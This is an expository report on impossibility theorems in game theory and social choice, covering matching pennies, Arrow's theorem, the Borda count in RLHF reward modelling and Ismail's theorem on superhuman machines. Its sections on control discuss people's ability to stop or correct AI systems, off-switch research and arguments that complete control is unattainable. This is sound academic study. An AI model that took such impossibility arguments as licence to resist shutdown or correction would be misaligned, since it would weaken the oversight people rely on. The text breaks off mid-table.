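# Game-theoretic impossibility theorems about AI control, and what dropping one assumption does

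## What is a no-go theorem in game theory?

A no-go theorem, also called an impossibility theorem, is a proof that a stated set of premises cannot all be true. Each premise usually looks acceptable by itself, but anyone who holds all of them must give up at least one. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its no-go theorems start from premises about what the participants want, what they know about each other and how they choose. Some of these theorems concern AI. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) set out to prove that a superhuman machine cannot coexist with a rational, unpredictable person who has access to its strategy.

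### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has two players with three strategies each, and the usual payoffs are 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Payoffs are numbers that represent preferences, and they need not be monetary or selfish. As Nachbar (2023) points out in *Game Theory Basics I*, an altruist's payoff can include what the other player receives, so finding generous players in an experiment does not refute the theory.

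A pure strategy is a full plan of play that involves no chance, such as "show rock". A mixed strategy chooses among such plans at random, for example by showing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Against an opponent who randomizes, a player compares strategies by their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Nachbar gives the example of an opponent who shows rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, rock earns 0 × 1/6 − 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/6 on average. Scissors also earns 1/6, and paper loses 1/3. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other player does, so rock and scissors are both best responses to this opponent.

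A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In Nachbar's version of the game Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they receive 8 and 10; if both choose B, they receive 10 and 8; and if their choices differ, they receive nothing. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, because in either case a player who switched alone would receive nothing.

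Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because the two payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Battle of the Sexes is a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, describes general-sum games as those where winning or losing is not clearly defined. In Battle of the Sexes, a player who gets 8 while the other gets 10 does worse than the other player but far better than with nothing, so it is not obvious that this player has lost.

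Backward induction is the standard method for solving games in which players move in turn. As *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) explains, one finds the best choice at the final decision, takes it as given, and steps back to the decision before, continuing until the first move. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split 100 units, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. The responder does better by accepting any positive share, so the proposer can keep 99 (or all 100, if a responder who is offered nothing accepts anyway). This result assumes that players maximize their payoffs and expect each other to do the same. People in experiments often play differently, as *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) notes.

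### Where the term comes from

"No-go" is more a physicist's word than a mathematician's, according to *No-Go Theorems* (2013), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog. Its examples are the perpetual-motion machine, which thermodynamics rules out, and faster-than-light communication, which relativity rules out. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, define the term more strictly, as a formal argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions together conflicts with certain predictions of a theory, so physicists must abandon at least one assumption.

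The model case for no-go theorems is the one John Bell proved in 1964. Experimenters in two distant laboratories measure particles from a common source and find that their results are correlated. Bell's theorem has two premises. The first, locality, is that common causes in the past and events inside each laboratory account for the whole correlation. The second, freedom of choice, is that the experimenters' choices of what to measure are statistically independent of those common causes. Together, these premises imply that a certain combination of four correlations cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts 2√2, about 2.83, for suitable measurements, and decades of experiments have found values above 2. These results rule out every theory that satisfies both premises, including theories that nobody has yet written down.

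A no-go theorem alone never shows which premise to give up, so people who trust the premises to different degrees will draw different conclusions from the same proof (Dardashti 2021, *No-Go Theorems*). The list of premises may also be incomplete. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five explicit conditions, that the symmetries of space and time can be combined with the internal symmetries of particles only trivially, with neither affecting the other. Attempts to unify the two largely stopped. But within a few years three groups pursuing other aims had combined them, in what became supersymmetry, by representing symmetries with a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted. Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is at first best read as a "go theorem", a guide to the routes that remain open.

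In *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023) compare proving a no-go theorem to trying a combination lock. The premises are the dial settings, and a theorem such as Kenneth Arrow's, on combining voters' preferences, proves only that the chosen setting does not open the lock. They add that this view suits some theorems better than others. Bell's premises are hard to revise, while Arrow's were modelling choices to begin with.

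Proving that something is impossible is different from showing that it is hard or that nobody has managed it. Apt and Simon prove that every finite game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves has an equilibrium that backward induction finds. Chess is such a game under rules that force every game to end, so a complete solution exists. Finding it is hard because there are so many positions, which is why Ismail thought in 2022 that it was unreasonable to expect a solution soon. Checkers was once unsolved for the same reason, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues established that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. More computing power helps with this kind of difficulty, but it cannot remove a contradiction among premises.

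The distinction helps people know when to stop trying, as the computer scientist Nancy Lynch wrote in 1989 in a passage that the blog post *What good are impossibility results* reprints. She also observed that most engineers carry on after hearing an impossibility proof, and she attributed this to their often having some flexibility in their goals rather than to obstinacy.

### A no-go theorem with two coins

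The game of matching pennies is small enough to show a complete theorem. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin at the same moment. If the sides match, Ann wins 1 and Bob loses 1. If they differ, Bob wins 1 and Ann loses 1. Consider four premises:

1. Ann's strategy is a best response to what she predicts Bob will do.
2. Bob's strategy is a best response to what he predicts Ann will do.
3. Both predictions are correct.
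4. Both play pure strategies, so that each simply settles on heads or on tails.

The four assumptions cannot all hold, although each looks harmless. The first two require ordinary good sense, the third requires good information, and the fourth requires only that people make up their minds. With pure strategies there are four possible outcomes, and if both predictions are correct, someone has made a mistake in every one of them.

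| Ann shows | Bob shows | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff | Who failed to best-respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | −1 | Bob, who predicted heads and should have shown tails |
| Heads | Tails | −1 | 1 | Ann, who predicted tails and should have shown tails |
| Tails | Heads | −1 | 1 | Ann, who predicted heads and should have shown heads |
| Tails | Tails | 1 | −1 | Bob, who predicted tails and should have shown heads |

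Two players who best-respond to correct predictions of each other's moves are in a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem amounts to the familiar fact that matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) proves more generally that in any two-player game, if the players know each other's payoffs, rationality and expectations, then those expectations form a Nash equilibrium.

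Now remove the premises one at a time.

Suppose Ann doesn't have to best-respond. Bob predicts heads and shows tails. Ann correctly predicts tails but shows heads anyway, out of habit or stubbornness. Bob has best-responded, both predictions are right, and both strategies are pure. Nachbar's example of a player like Ann is Bart Simpson, who always plays rock against his sister Lisa and loses to her paper.

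If we instead drop the assumption that Bob best-responds, both players can show heads. Bob knows that Ann will show heads and does the same, so he loses 1, but this is consistent with the remaining assumptions.

Suppose instead that predictions may be wrong. Ann expects heads from Bob and shows heads, while Bob expects heads from Ann and shows tails. A single wrong prediction, Ann's, is enough for both to respond sensibly to what they expect.

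Finally, suppose the players can use mixed strategies and both toss a fair coin. Each correctly predicts that the other will show heads with probability one half. If Bob shows heads with probability *q*, Ann expects *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. At *q* = 1/2 both are 0, so every strategy is a best response for her, including the coin toss. The same calculation holds for Bob. No other probabilities allow both players to predict correctly and choose best responses. If *q* were above one half, Ann would have to show heads for certain and Bob would then have to show tails for certain, making *q* = 0, a contradiction. If *q* were below one half, the same argument with heads and tails swapped would give *q* = 1, also a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to Ann's probabilities.

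Premises are consistent when at least one example satisfies all of them. The four premises about Ann and Bob are inconsistent, but the four examples above show that any three of them are consistent. This makes the no-go theorem tight, meaning that removing any one premise leaves the rest consistent. To relax a premise is to drop it or replace it with a weaker one. Weakening "both predictions are correct" to "at least one prediction is correct" removes the contradiction, since Ann can be wrong while Bob is right. Weakening "both play pure strategies" to "at least one does" does not remove it. If Ann settles on heads and Bob predicts it, his only best response is to settle on tails, so both play pure strategies and the contradiction returns. Bell's theorem is similarly resilient. Del Santo and Gisin report that any nonzero degree of freedom of choice, however small, is enough to derive a ceiling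 of Bell's kind.

Tossing coins avoids the impossibility only because a correct prediction of a mixed strategy is a correct probability. If the premise required each player to foresee the side the other's coin will actually show, tossing coins would not help, because Ann would be certain to match and Bob would be certain to mismatch, which cannot both happen.

Game theorists also disagree about what a mixed strategy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the classic reason to randomize deliberately, that an opponent who can predict your side of the coin will beat you. But it also records a dispute over whether players actually randomize or whether the probabilities express their opponents' uncertainty. Aumann and Brandenburger take the second view. On that view, Bob may already have chosen tails, and the probability of one half describes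 Ann's uncertainty about his choice. Allowing mixed strategies then comes close to dropping the requirement that Ann know what Bob will do.

The little theorem, like Coleman and Mandula's, has an unlisted premise, which is that Ann and Bob show their coins at the same moment. Apt and Simon also analyse the version in which one player goes first and the other watches. If Ann goes first, Bob can use the rule "show the opposite of whatever Ann shows" and win every time, because he sees her choice before making his own. Ann predicts this rule correctly, and since she loses 1 whichever side she picks, either side is a best response. Both play pure strategies. All four listed premises hold, and there is no contradiction.

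### What "control" means

In this report, control means people's ability to stop, correct or redirect an AI system, whatever the system prefers. If a system switches itself off because it prefers to, people control it only if they could also have switched it off against its preference.

In a paper on containing advanced AI, Sawsan Haider defines complete control much more strictly, as full predictability of the system's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether control in the narrower sense is possible. An operator who can't predict a chess program's next move can still turn the program off. A proof about control therefore needs a definition of control, just as the theorem about Ann and Bob needed a definition of "correct".

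*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) presents impossibility theorems as guidelines and warnings for people who work on AI safety and policy. Researchers have applied game-theoretic results to several questions about control. One is whether a person who can read a machine's strategy can always keep the machine from gaining the advantage, and another is what happens when the machine can predict the person instead. Others are whether a useful agent can be indifferent to someone pressing its off switch, and when a machine would let a person decide whether to press it.

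## When does dropping one premise remove a contradiction?

In the coin theorem, dropping any one of the four premises removes the contradiction. In many other no-go theorems, at least one premise can be dropped without removing the contradiction, and some premises may not contribute to it at all.

### Premises that matter and premises that don't

Suppose someone adds a fifth premise to the coin theorem, that Ann is left-handed. The new premise is redundant because the other four are already contradictory, so dropping it does not remove the contradiction.

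A premise can also contradict itself, as "Ann wins every round and Bob wins at least one" does. Any list that contains it is contradictory, so dropping a different premise doesn't help. A list can also contain two separate contradictions. If the premises are that Ann is taller than Bob, shorter than Bob, older than Bob and younger than Bob, dropping any one of them still leaves a contradiction.

The premises of a tight theorem form a minimal contradictory set, meaning that they cannot all be true, but dropping any one of them leaves the rest consistent. In all these cases, dropping a premise from a list makes the list consistent exactly when the premise belongs to every minimal contradictory set in the list. If one of these sets lacks the premise, that set remains in the list, which is therefore still contradictory. If all of them contain the premise, dropping it leaves no minimal contradictory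 set. The remaining list is then consistent, because every finite contradictory list contains at least one such set.

Proving that a theorem is tight takes an example for each premise, which violates that premise and satisfies all the others. It is not enough that nobody can see a contradiction among the premises that remain. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, describe a case in which experts overlooked one. Suppose a person will receive one prize from a set without knowing which, and the prizes are numbered from 1, the best, to 4, the worst. In 2000 Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu published a theorem about a particular way of ranking such sets, which compares their worst prizes and breaks ties by their best. According to the theorem, this ranking satisfies four conditions:

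- **Dominance:** a prize for certain is better than a set that contains it and a worse prize, and that set is better than the worse prize for certain.
- **Non-reversal:** if one set is better than another, adding the same new prize to both does not make it the worse one.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** a middling prize for certain is better than a set containing one better and one worse prize.
- **Top monotonicity:** in a set of two prizes, replacing the better one with a still better one improves the set.

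Three years later Arlegi pointed out that the ranking violates non-reversal. It places {2} above {1, 3} because the worst prize in {1, 3} is worse. But when prize 4 is added to both sets, their worst prizes are equal, and {1, 3, 4} comes out ahead because of prize 1. This left open whether some other ranking could satisfy all four conditions. Geist and Endriss found by computer that none can, as long as the ranking is transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Uncertainty aversion makes {2} better than {1, 3}, so by non-reversal {2, 4} is at least as good as {1, 3, 4}. Dominance makes {3, 4} better than {4}, so by non-reversal {1, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4}. So {2, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4}, but top monotonicity makes {2, 4} worse. Geist and Endriss also give four rankings, each of which violates a different condition and satisfies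 the other three, which proves that all four are needed for the contradiction.

Instead of dropping a premise, one can weaken it by replacing it with something it implies. If the weaker premise still contradicts the others, the result is a stronger impossibility theorem. If the contradiction disappears, dropping the premise would have removed it too, but weakening keeps some of what the premise was meant to secure. Dropping a premise can also remove a contradiction that remains when the premise is only weakened, as with the coin theorem's premise about pure strategies.

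### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is the standard case for studying escapes from a contradiction. Arrow asked how a group can combine its members' rankings of some alternatives into a single social ranking. The rankings may contain ties, and a list with one ranking for each person is a profile. A rule turns profiles into social preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five premises in their standard form:

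1. **Unrestricted Domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
2. **Social Ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It compares every pair of alternatives and it is transitive.
3. **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does society.
4. **Nondictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences society shares in every profile.
5. **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives** (Independence for short): if each person's preference between *x* and *y* is the same in two profiles, then society's preference between *x* and *y* is also the same in both.

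Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. With just three people and three alternatives, each person has 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so a rule must produce a result for 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

Majority rule satisfies the other four premises but can violate Social Ordering. Suppose person 1 ranks the alternatives A, B, C, person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever alternative the group chooses, two of the three people prefer the same other alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule satisfies all five premises.

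### Five ways out

The theorem is tight, as one rule for each premise shows.

| Premise dropped | A rule that satisfies the other four | How it violates the dropped premise |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | Majority rule for an odd number of people with sufficiently varied single-peaked preferences | It does not cover profiles like Condorcet's |
| Social Ordering | Majority rule for all profiles | It produces cycles |
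| Weak Pareto | An imposed ranking, always A, B, C | A stays above C even if everyone prefers C |
| Nondictatorship | Person 1's ranking, whatever the others prefer | Person 1 is a dictator |
| Independence | The Borda count | Moving a third alternative can reverse the order of two others |

The imposed ranking and the dictatorship show that Weak Pareto and Nondictatorship are necessary for the contradiction, but nobody who wants to combine people's preferences would use either rule. The other three rules are serious proposals, though each has a drawback.

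Preferences are single-peaked when everyone judges the alternatives by their position on the same scale, and each person has a favourite point and likes the alternatives less and less in either direction from it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three bears choose the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks it hot, warm, cold; Mama cold, warm, hot; and Baby warm, hot, cold. Warm beats both of the others by two votes to one, and hot beats cold by two to one, so there is no cycle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle when the number of voters is odd, and that the winner is the favourite of the median voter, here Baby. The usefulness of this escape depends on whether people's preferences are in fact single-peaked, which is more likely on a question of cost or temperature than on one that mixes several concerns. Some evidence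 suggests that group discussion can move preferences towards this pattern.

Dropping one premise can also change what another one means. For example, a committee of three might decide by majority, with one member, Zelig, who always adopts the ranking of whoever sits closest to him. Zelig is then always in the majority, so he is a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he only follows. With an unrestricted domain, someone who only follows can't be a dictator, because a dictator then prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

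### Weakening transitivity

If a group drops Social Ordering and keeps majority rule, its decisions can depend on the order of the votes. In Condorcet's example, a committee that first compares A with B, and then the winner with C, chooses C. If it first compares B with C, and then the winner with A, it chooses A.

A more modest change is to require transitivity only of strict social preference, not of indifference. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker premise is consistent with Arrow's other four. One rule that satisfies all five is that society strictly prefers *x* to *y* if everyone does, and is otherwise indifferent. Suppose one person ranks the alternatives C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. Both prefer C to A, so society does too. They disagree about A and B, and about B and C, so society is indifferent in both cases. Social indifference is therefore not transitive, because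 if it were, society would also be indifferent between C and A.

This rule avoids the contradiction, but it lets any one person block any strict social preference. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, proved that every rule satisfying Unrestricted Domain, Weak Pareto, Independence and transitive strict preference has a group of oligarchs. Society adopts any strict preference they all share and never goes against a strict preference that any one of them holds. Gibbard named this a liberum veto oligarchy. Under the unanimity rule, everyone is an oligarch, while a dictatorship is an oligarchy of one. Adding the premise that there is no such oligarchy to the four conditions therefore gives a new impossibility theorem. Someone who objected to dictators because they have too much power will probably object to oligarchs too.

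### The Borda count and Independence

In the Borda count, each person gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, blue scores 3 × 2 = 6, and green scores 2 × 1 = 2. Red wins, even though three of the five people put blue first.

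If the two people who like red best swap their other two colours, their ranking becomes red, blue, green. Red still scores 7, but blue rises to 8 and green falls to 0, so blue wins. The same two people prefer red to blue and the same three prefer blue to red, but the social preference between the two colours has reversed, which Independence forbids.

With the same numbers, people can exploit the rule. If the two people's honest ranking is red, blue, green and they vote that way, blue wins by 8 to 7. If they pretend to like blue least, red wins by 7 to 6. For this reason, the political scientist Iain McLean has argued that voting methods should satisfy Independence.

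There are also good arguments against Independence. Gerry Mackie observes that it requires the social preference between Al Gore and George W. Bush in 2000 to be independent of what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot and was not irrelevant in any ordinary sense. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, objects that Independence prevents a rule from considering how strong people's preferences are. Maskin's weaker version lets the social preference between two alternatives also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. It permits the reversal in the colour example, because the two people moved green out from between red and blue. Maskin found that this condition and several other common ones do not contradict each other, and that only the Borda count satisfies them all.

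Whether the Borda count is the only rule left depends on the number of candidates and on how Independence is weakened. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy Maskin's condition and other sensible conditions but are far from the Borda count. For more than three candidates and finitely many voters, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of Maskin's result. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weakened Independence differently and, with five other conditions, arrived at another method, Split Cycle. So people who agree to relax Independence can still end up with different voting rules.

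### When the voters are training an AI model

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of responses to a prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When the raters disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to applying a voting rule.

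With the usual fitting method, that rule is close to the Borda count (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The method assumes that a rater prefers one response to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first response's score minus the second's. Suppose there is unlimited data and each response can have any score. Then, at the best fit, each response's average predicted chance of winning a comparison equals its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank responses by how often they win against the others, which is the Borda ranking.

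Current methods therefore violate Independence, and their results also depend on which responses are compared. If the colours are responses and there is no green one, blue beats red by 3 to 2. Adding a green response gives red five more wins and blue three more, which puts red ahead by 7 to 6. Adding a near-copy of the green response extends the lead to 12 to 9. This is a practical problem because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers must then decide what counts as close.

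These methods can also violate Weak Pareto, even though Arrow's theorem requires giving up only one premise. In practice, a reward model's scores can't be set independently, because one function with shared parameters computes them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if this function is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it.

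Other researchers give up Social Ordering instead. A reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no majority cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025). Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores. It uses a zero-sum game in which each player offers a response, and the payoff is the margin by which raters prefer it to the other player's. The model learns an equilibrium strategy, and this strategy is usually mixed when there is a cycle. In Condorcet's example it picks A, B and C with probability one third each, as in rock-paper-scissors. If one response beats every other by a majority, the strategy always picks that one, so in the colour example it picks blue.

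Halpern and colleagues also compare how far each approach can fall short of the best average satisfaction among raters. They divide the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve by what the method achieves, and consider the worst case. The ratio depends on η, which measures how reliably raters choose what they prefer. For large η, and without the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the ratio is about η/2 for Nash learning and at least about η for the Borda-like method. No method that uses one comparison from each rater can achieve a lower ratio than Nash learning does. This is a good argument for giving up a single ranking, at least where raters often disagree.

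Arrow's theorem doesn't settle how to train a language model. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model has a vast range of possible responses, and it changes while raters are still judging it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats results like Arrow's as suggestive warnings rather than decisive ones.

### What else a theorem takes for granted

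Besides his five listed premises, Arrow assumed that people supply only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is another way to avoid the impossibility if they can supply grades. Dardashti proposes looking for such unlisted assumptions by dividing a no-go result into five parts. His main example is Coleman and Mandula's theorem on combining two kinds of symmetry.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
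|---|---|---|
| Goal | What people hope to achieve, or to rule out | Combining the two kinds of symmetry non-trivially |
| Physical assumptions | Claims about the world that the proof uses | There are finitely many types of particle below any given mass |
| Mathematical structure | The objects that represent these claims, and the methods of proof | Lie algebras, which represent symmetries |
| Framework | The theory, model or branch of mathematics in which the proof takes place | S-matrix theory, which describes how particles scatter |
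| Background | Well-supported claims that the result must not violate | Measurable quantities have real values (from an earlier theorem by O'Raifeartaigh) |

In a no-go result, what follows from the assumptions, structure and framework conflicts with the goal or background. Changing any of these five might remove the conflict. The physicists working on symmetries had already changed some of them. In 1964 McGlinn proved a purely mathematical no-go theorem. O'Raifeartaigh's more general theorem of 1965 allowed some combinations of symmetries mathematically, but he considered them physically unreasonable. Coleman and Mandula then moved to S-matrix theory, where they could drop O'Raifeartaigh's restriction to finite algebras but needed further physical assumptions.

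The symmetries can be combined by using a graded Lie algebra instead of an ordinary one. An ordinary Lie algebra relates two transformations *a* and *b* through the difference *ab* − *ba*, while a graded one also uses the sum *ab* + *ba* for some transformations. Mathematicians had introduced graded algebras in the mid-1950s, before anyone proved the theorem. But checking the theorem's five listed conditions one by one would not have revealed this option, because the use of ordinary Lie algebras was not on the list.

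This is the reasoning behind Dardashti's phrase "go theorem". Changing one part may succeed, as it did here. It may also lead to another no-go theorem or to unacceptable consequences, as weakening transitivity did in Arrow's case. Each such failure is a reason to keep the original assumption and to believe that the goal is impossible. Theorems about AI should be examined in the same way. *Impossibility Results in AI* reports that some of the theorems it surveys have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

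Readers of Arrow's theorem disagree about which part to give up. The political scientist William Riker concluded from it that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is incoherent. In Dardashti's terms, he gave up the goal. Maskin blames Independence. Gibbard questions what he calls fixity, the assumption that one social preference relation determines the group's choice whatever alternatives are available. He argues that Arrow's own case for Independence undermines fixity. All three accept Arrow's proof, so to settle their disagreement they would need to argue about the premises.

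### Searching for contradictions by computer

Arrow's theorem covers any number of people and any number of alternatives above two, so a computer can't check every case. In 2009 Tang and Lin proved two lemmas that reduce the theorem to the case of two people and three alternatives. Even this case has too many possible rules to try them all. If nobody is ever indifferent, there are 36 profiles and about 10²⁸ ways to assign strict social rankings to all of them. Tang and Lin therefore translated the premises into simple logical conditions and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether such conditions can all be true together. They can't, and with the lemmas this proves the theorem. Tang and Lin also searched for a rule directly, abandoning each partial rule as soon as it broke a condition. That search takes less than a second, according to *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice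 Theory* (2014). The same search method also proved Sen's theorem that Weak Pareto and Unrestricted Domain conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preference prevails.

Geist and Endriss went from checking known theorems to looking for new ones. They took 20 conditions on ranking sets of prizes and tested every combination, about a million in all, for up to eight prizes. At one second per test, this would have taken about 100 days. They cut it to roughly one day by using the facts that adding premises to a contradictory set leaves it contradictory and removing premises from a consistent set leaves it consistent. They found 312,432 contradictory combinations, but only 84 of the resulting theorems were minimal. The rest added redundant premises to one of these or repeated it for more prizes. One of the 84 is trivial because it combines aversion to uncertainty with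 a liking for it. Two of the 20 conditions appear in none of the 84, so they never contribute to a contradiction within the range of the search.

Geist and Endriss proved that if conditions of a certain logical form, which all 20 have, contradict one another with some number of prizes, they also do so with any larger number. Conditions that are consistent with some number of prizes can still contradict one another with more. With four prizes, for example, there is a contradiction among uncertainty aversion, non-reversal and two further conditions: that adding a prize better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything makes it worse. Dropping the condition about worse prizes removes this contradiction, but with five prizes the remaining three conditions contradict one another. An example with few prizes can therefore prove that a theorem is tight for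 that number without proving it for larger numbers.

A SAT solver's answer is also only as reliable as the translation of the premises into logic. Proof checkers, which verify every step of a formal proof, can help. Wiedijk in 2007 and Nipkow in 2009 used them to verify human-written proofs of Arrow's theorem. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) uses a SAT solver to find the contradictions and the proof checker Lean to verify that a translation given to the solver is correct.

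## What does the theorem about superhuman machines say?

Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, considers a person and a machine that play games against each other. His theorem has four premises: the machine is superhuman, the person can see its strategy, the person is rational, and the machine cannot predict what the person will do. Ismail argues that the four cannot all be true, but any three can be true together. He does not claim that anyone could build a superhuman machine, or say when someone might.

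Ismail posted the first version in September 2022, revised it in November 2023 and published it in *Mathematical Social Sciences* in 2024. The names of the premises changed between versions.

| Premise | September 2022 | November 2023 | Journal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Machine | Superhuman AGI | Superhuman Machine | Superhuman Machine |
| Access | Access | Access to Machine's Strategy | Machine Strategy |
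| Rationality | Rationality | Rationality | Rationality |
| Unpredictability | Freedom of the Mind | Strategic Unpredictability | Strategic Unpredictability |

The definitions and proof below come from the November 2023 preprint. Ismail states the same result in the abstract of the journal version, the only part of that version used here.

### The contest

The games have two players, who move in turn, see all earlier moves and have finitely many options. Ismail calls the person H and the machine M. The machine has large but finite computing power. Given any such game, it produces a solution, which is a strategy (possibly mixed) for each player. If the game is too large to solve, the solution need not be optimal, and the machine may update it during play, as a chess engine does.

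Some games favour one side, so H and M play a contest in which they play the game, swap roles and play it again, just as players in a world chess championship have the white pieces equally often. They can repeat this pair of games any number of times. One player outperforms the other if that player's expected payoff is strictly higher however many times they repeat the pair.

The two preprints define outperforming slightly differently. In 2022 Ismail compared the payoffs from the strategies the players actually use. The 2023 definition requires only that a player have some strategy that would earn more than the opponent's current strategy. Read literally, this allows two players to outperform each other if each has a winning reply that it isn't using. The 2022 definition is used here, so a player who outperforms another earns more.

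### The four premises

Write *s*_H and *s*_M for the strategies of the person and the machine, and *u*_H and *u*_M for their expected payoffs.

1. **Superhuman Machine:** M outperforms H in at least one game; H outperforms M in no game; and in every game *G* there is some strategy *s*_H against which the machine earns at least the human average, so that *u*_M(*s*_M, *s*_H) ≥ μ(*G*).
2. **Access:** in every game, and at every point in it, H takes *s*_M as given.
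3. **Rationality:** H chooses an *s*_H that maximizes *u*_H(*s*_H, *s*_M).
4. **Unpredictability:** if M predicts the strategy *s*′_H, H is free to choose an *s*_H different from *s*′_H, in any game where H has at least two pure strategies.

If people have played the game *n* times, the human average μ(*G*) is the sum of both players' payoffs over all *n* plays, divided by 2*n*. The data can come from published experiments or from a tournament whose design experts agree on. In 2022 the third condition was looser, and experts had to judge that the machine's strategy was not below average. Ismail admitted that this was subjective and open to discussion.

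Having access to the machine is like having a chess engine open during a game. The 2022 version specifies that H may read the machine's source code and copy its strategy, but may not change the code or the computing power.

The unpredictability premise excludes a machine that has, in effect, programmed the person's brain and can therefore predict their decisions, exactly or as probabilities. Ismail considers the premise mild because a person who can see the machine's prediction can always do something else. He also speculates that a machine would find it harder to violate the premise if the brain works by quantum mechanics, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying arbitrary quantum states.

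The four premises are about who earns more in a game, not about control. A person could outperform a machine in every game and still have no way to switch it off.

### Why zero-sum games are not enough

Earlier work had assumed that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one at any game that can be won. Ismail wanted a definition that also covers general-sum games, so he counts an AI system as general only if it is superhuman in those too. He argues in King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) that most economic and social interactions are not zero-sum.

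His contradiction could not have come from a zero-sum game, because a machine can make sure that nobody outperforms it in one. Let *v* be the most that the first player can guarantee. Backward induction finds a strategy for each role whose worst result is as good as possible. With these strategies the machine earns at least *v* when it moves first and at least −*v* when it moves second, so it earns at least 0 over the contest. The person therefore earns at most 0, even after reading the machine's strategy. For example, if perfect play in chess leads to a draw, a machine that plays perfectly cannot lose even to someone who knows its every reply in advance.

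The third condition adds nothing in these games because the human average is always 0. A rational person with access also can't fall behind in them, so the machine could only meet the first condition, being ahead somewhere, in a general-sum game.

In general-sum games, a machine might avoid falling behind by keeping everyone's payoffs low, including its own. Ismail added the third condition to exclude such aggressive strategies. People set a fairly high standard for the machine. In a companion paper, *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), Ismail cites experiments on a variety of general-sum games with gains from cooperation, in which people regularly earn more than they would in a Nash equilibrium. A machine that only finds the equilibrium can therefore do worse than ordinary players.

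### The centipede game

The proof needs just one game in which the person outperforms the machine. Ismail uses the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced to show how counterintuitive backward induction can be. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or continue. The name comes from a version with 100 moves. With six moves and the payoffs Ismail uses, which are due to Robert Aumann, the game looks like this:

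| The game ends when | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First player stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second player stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| First player stops at move 5 | 6 | 5 |
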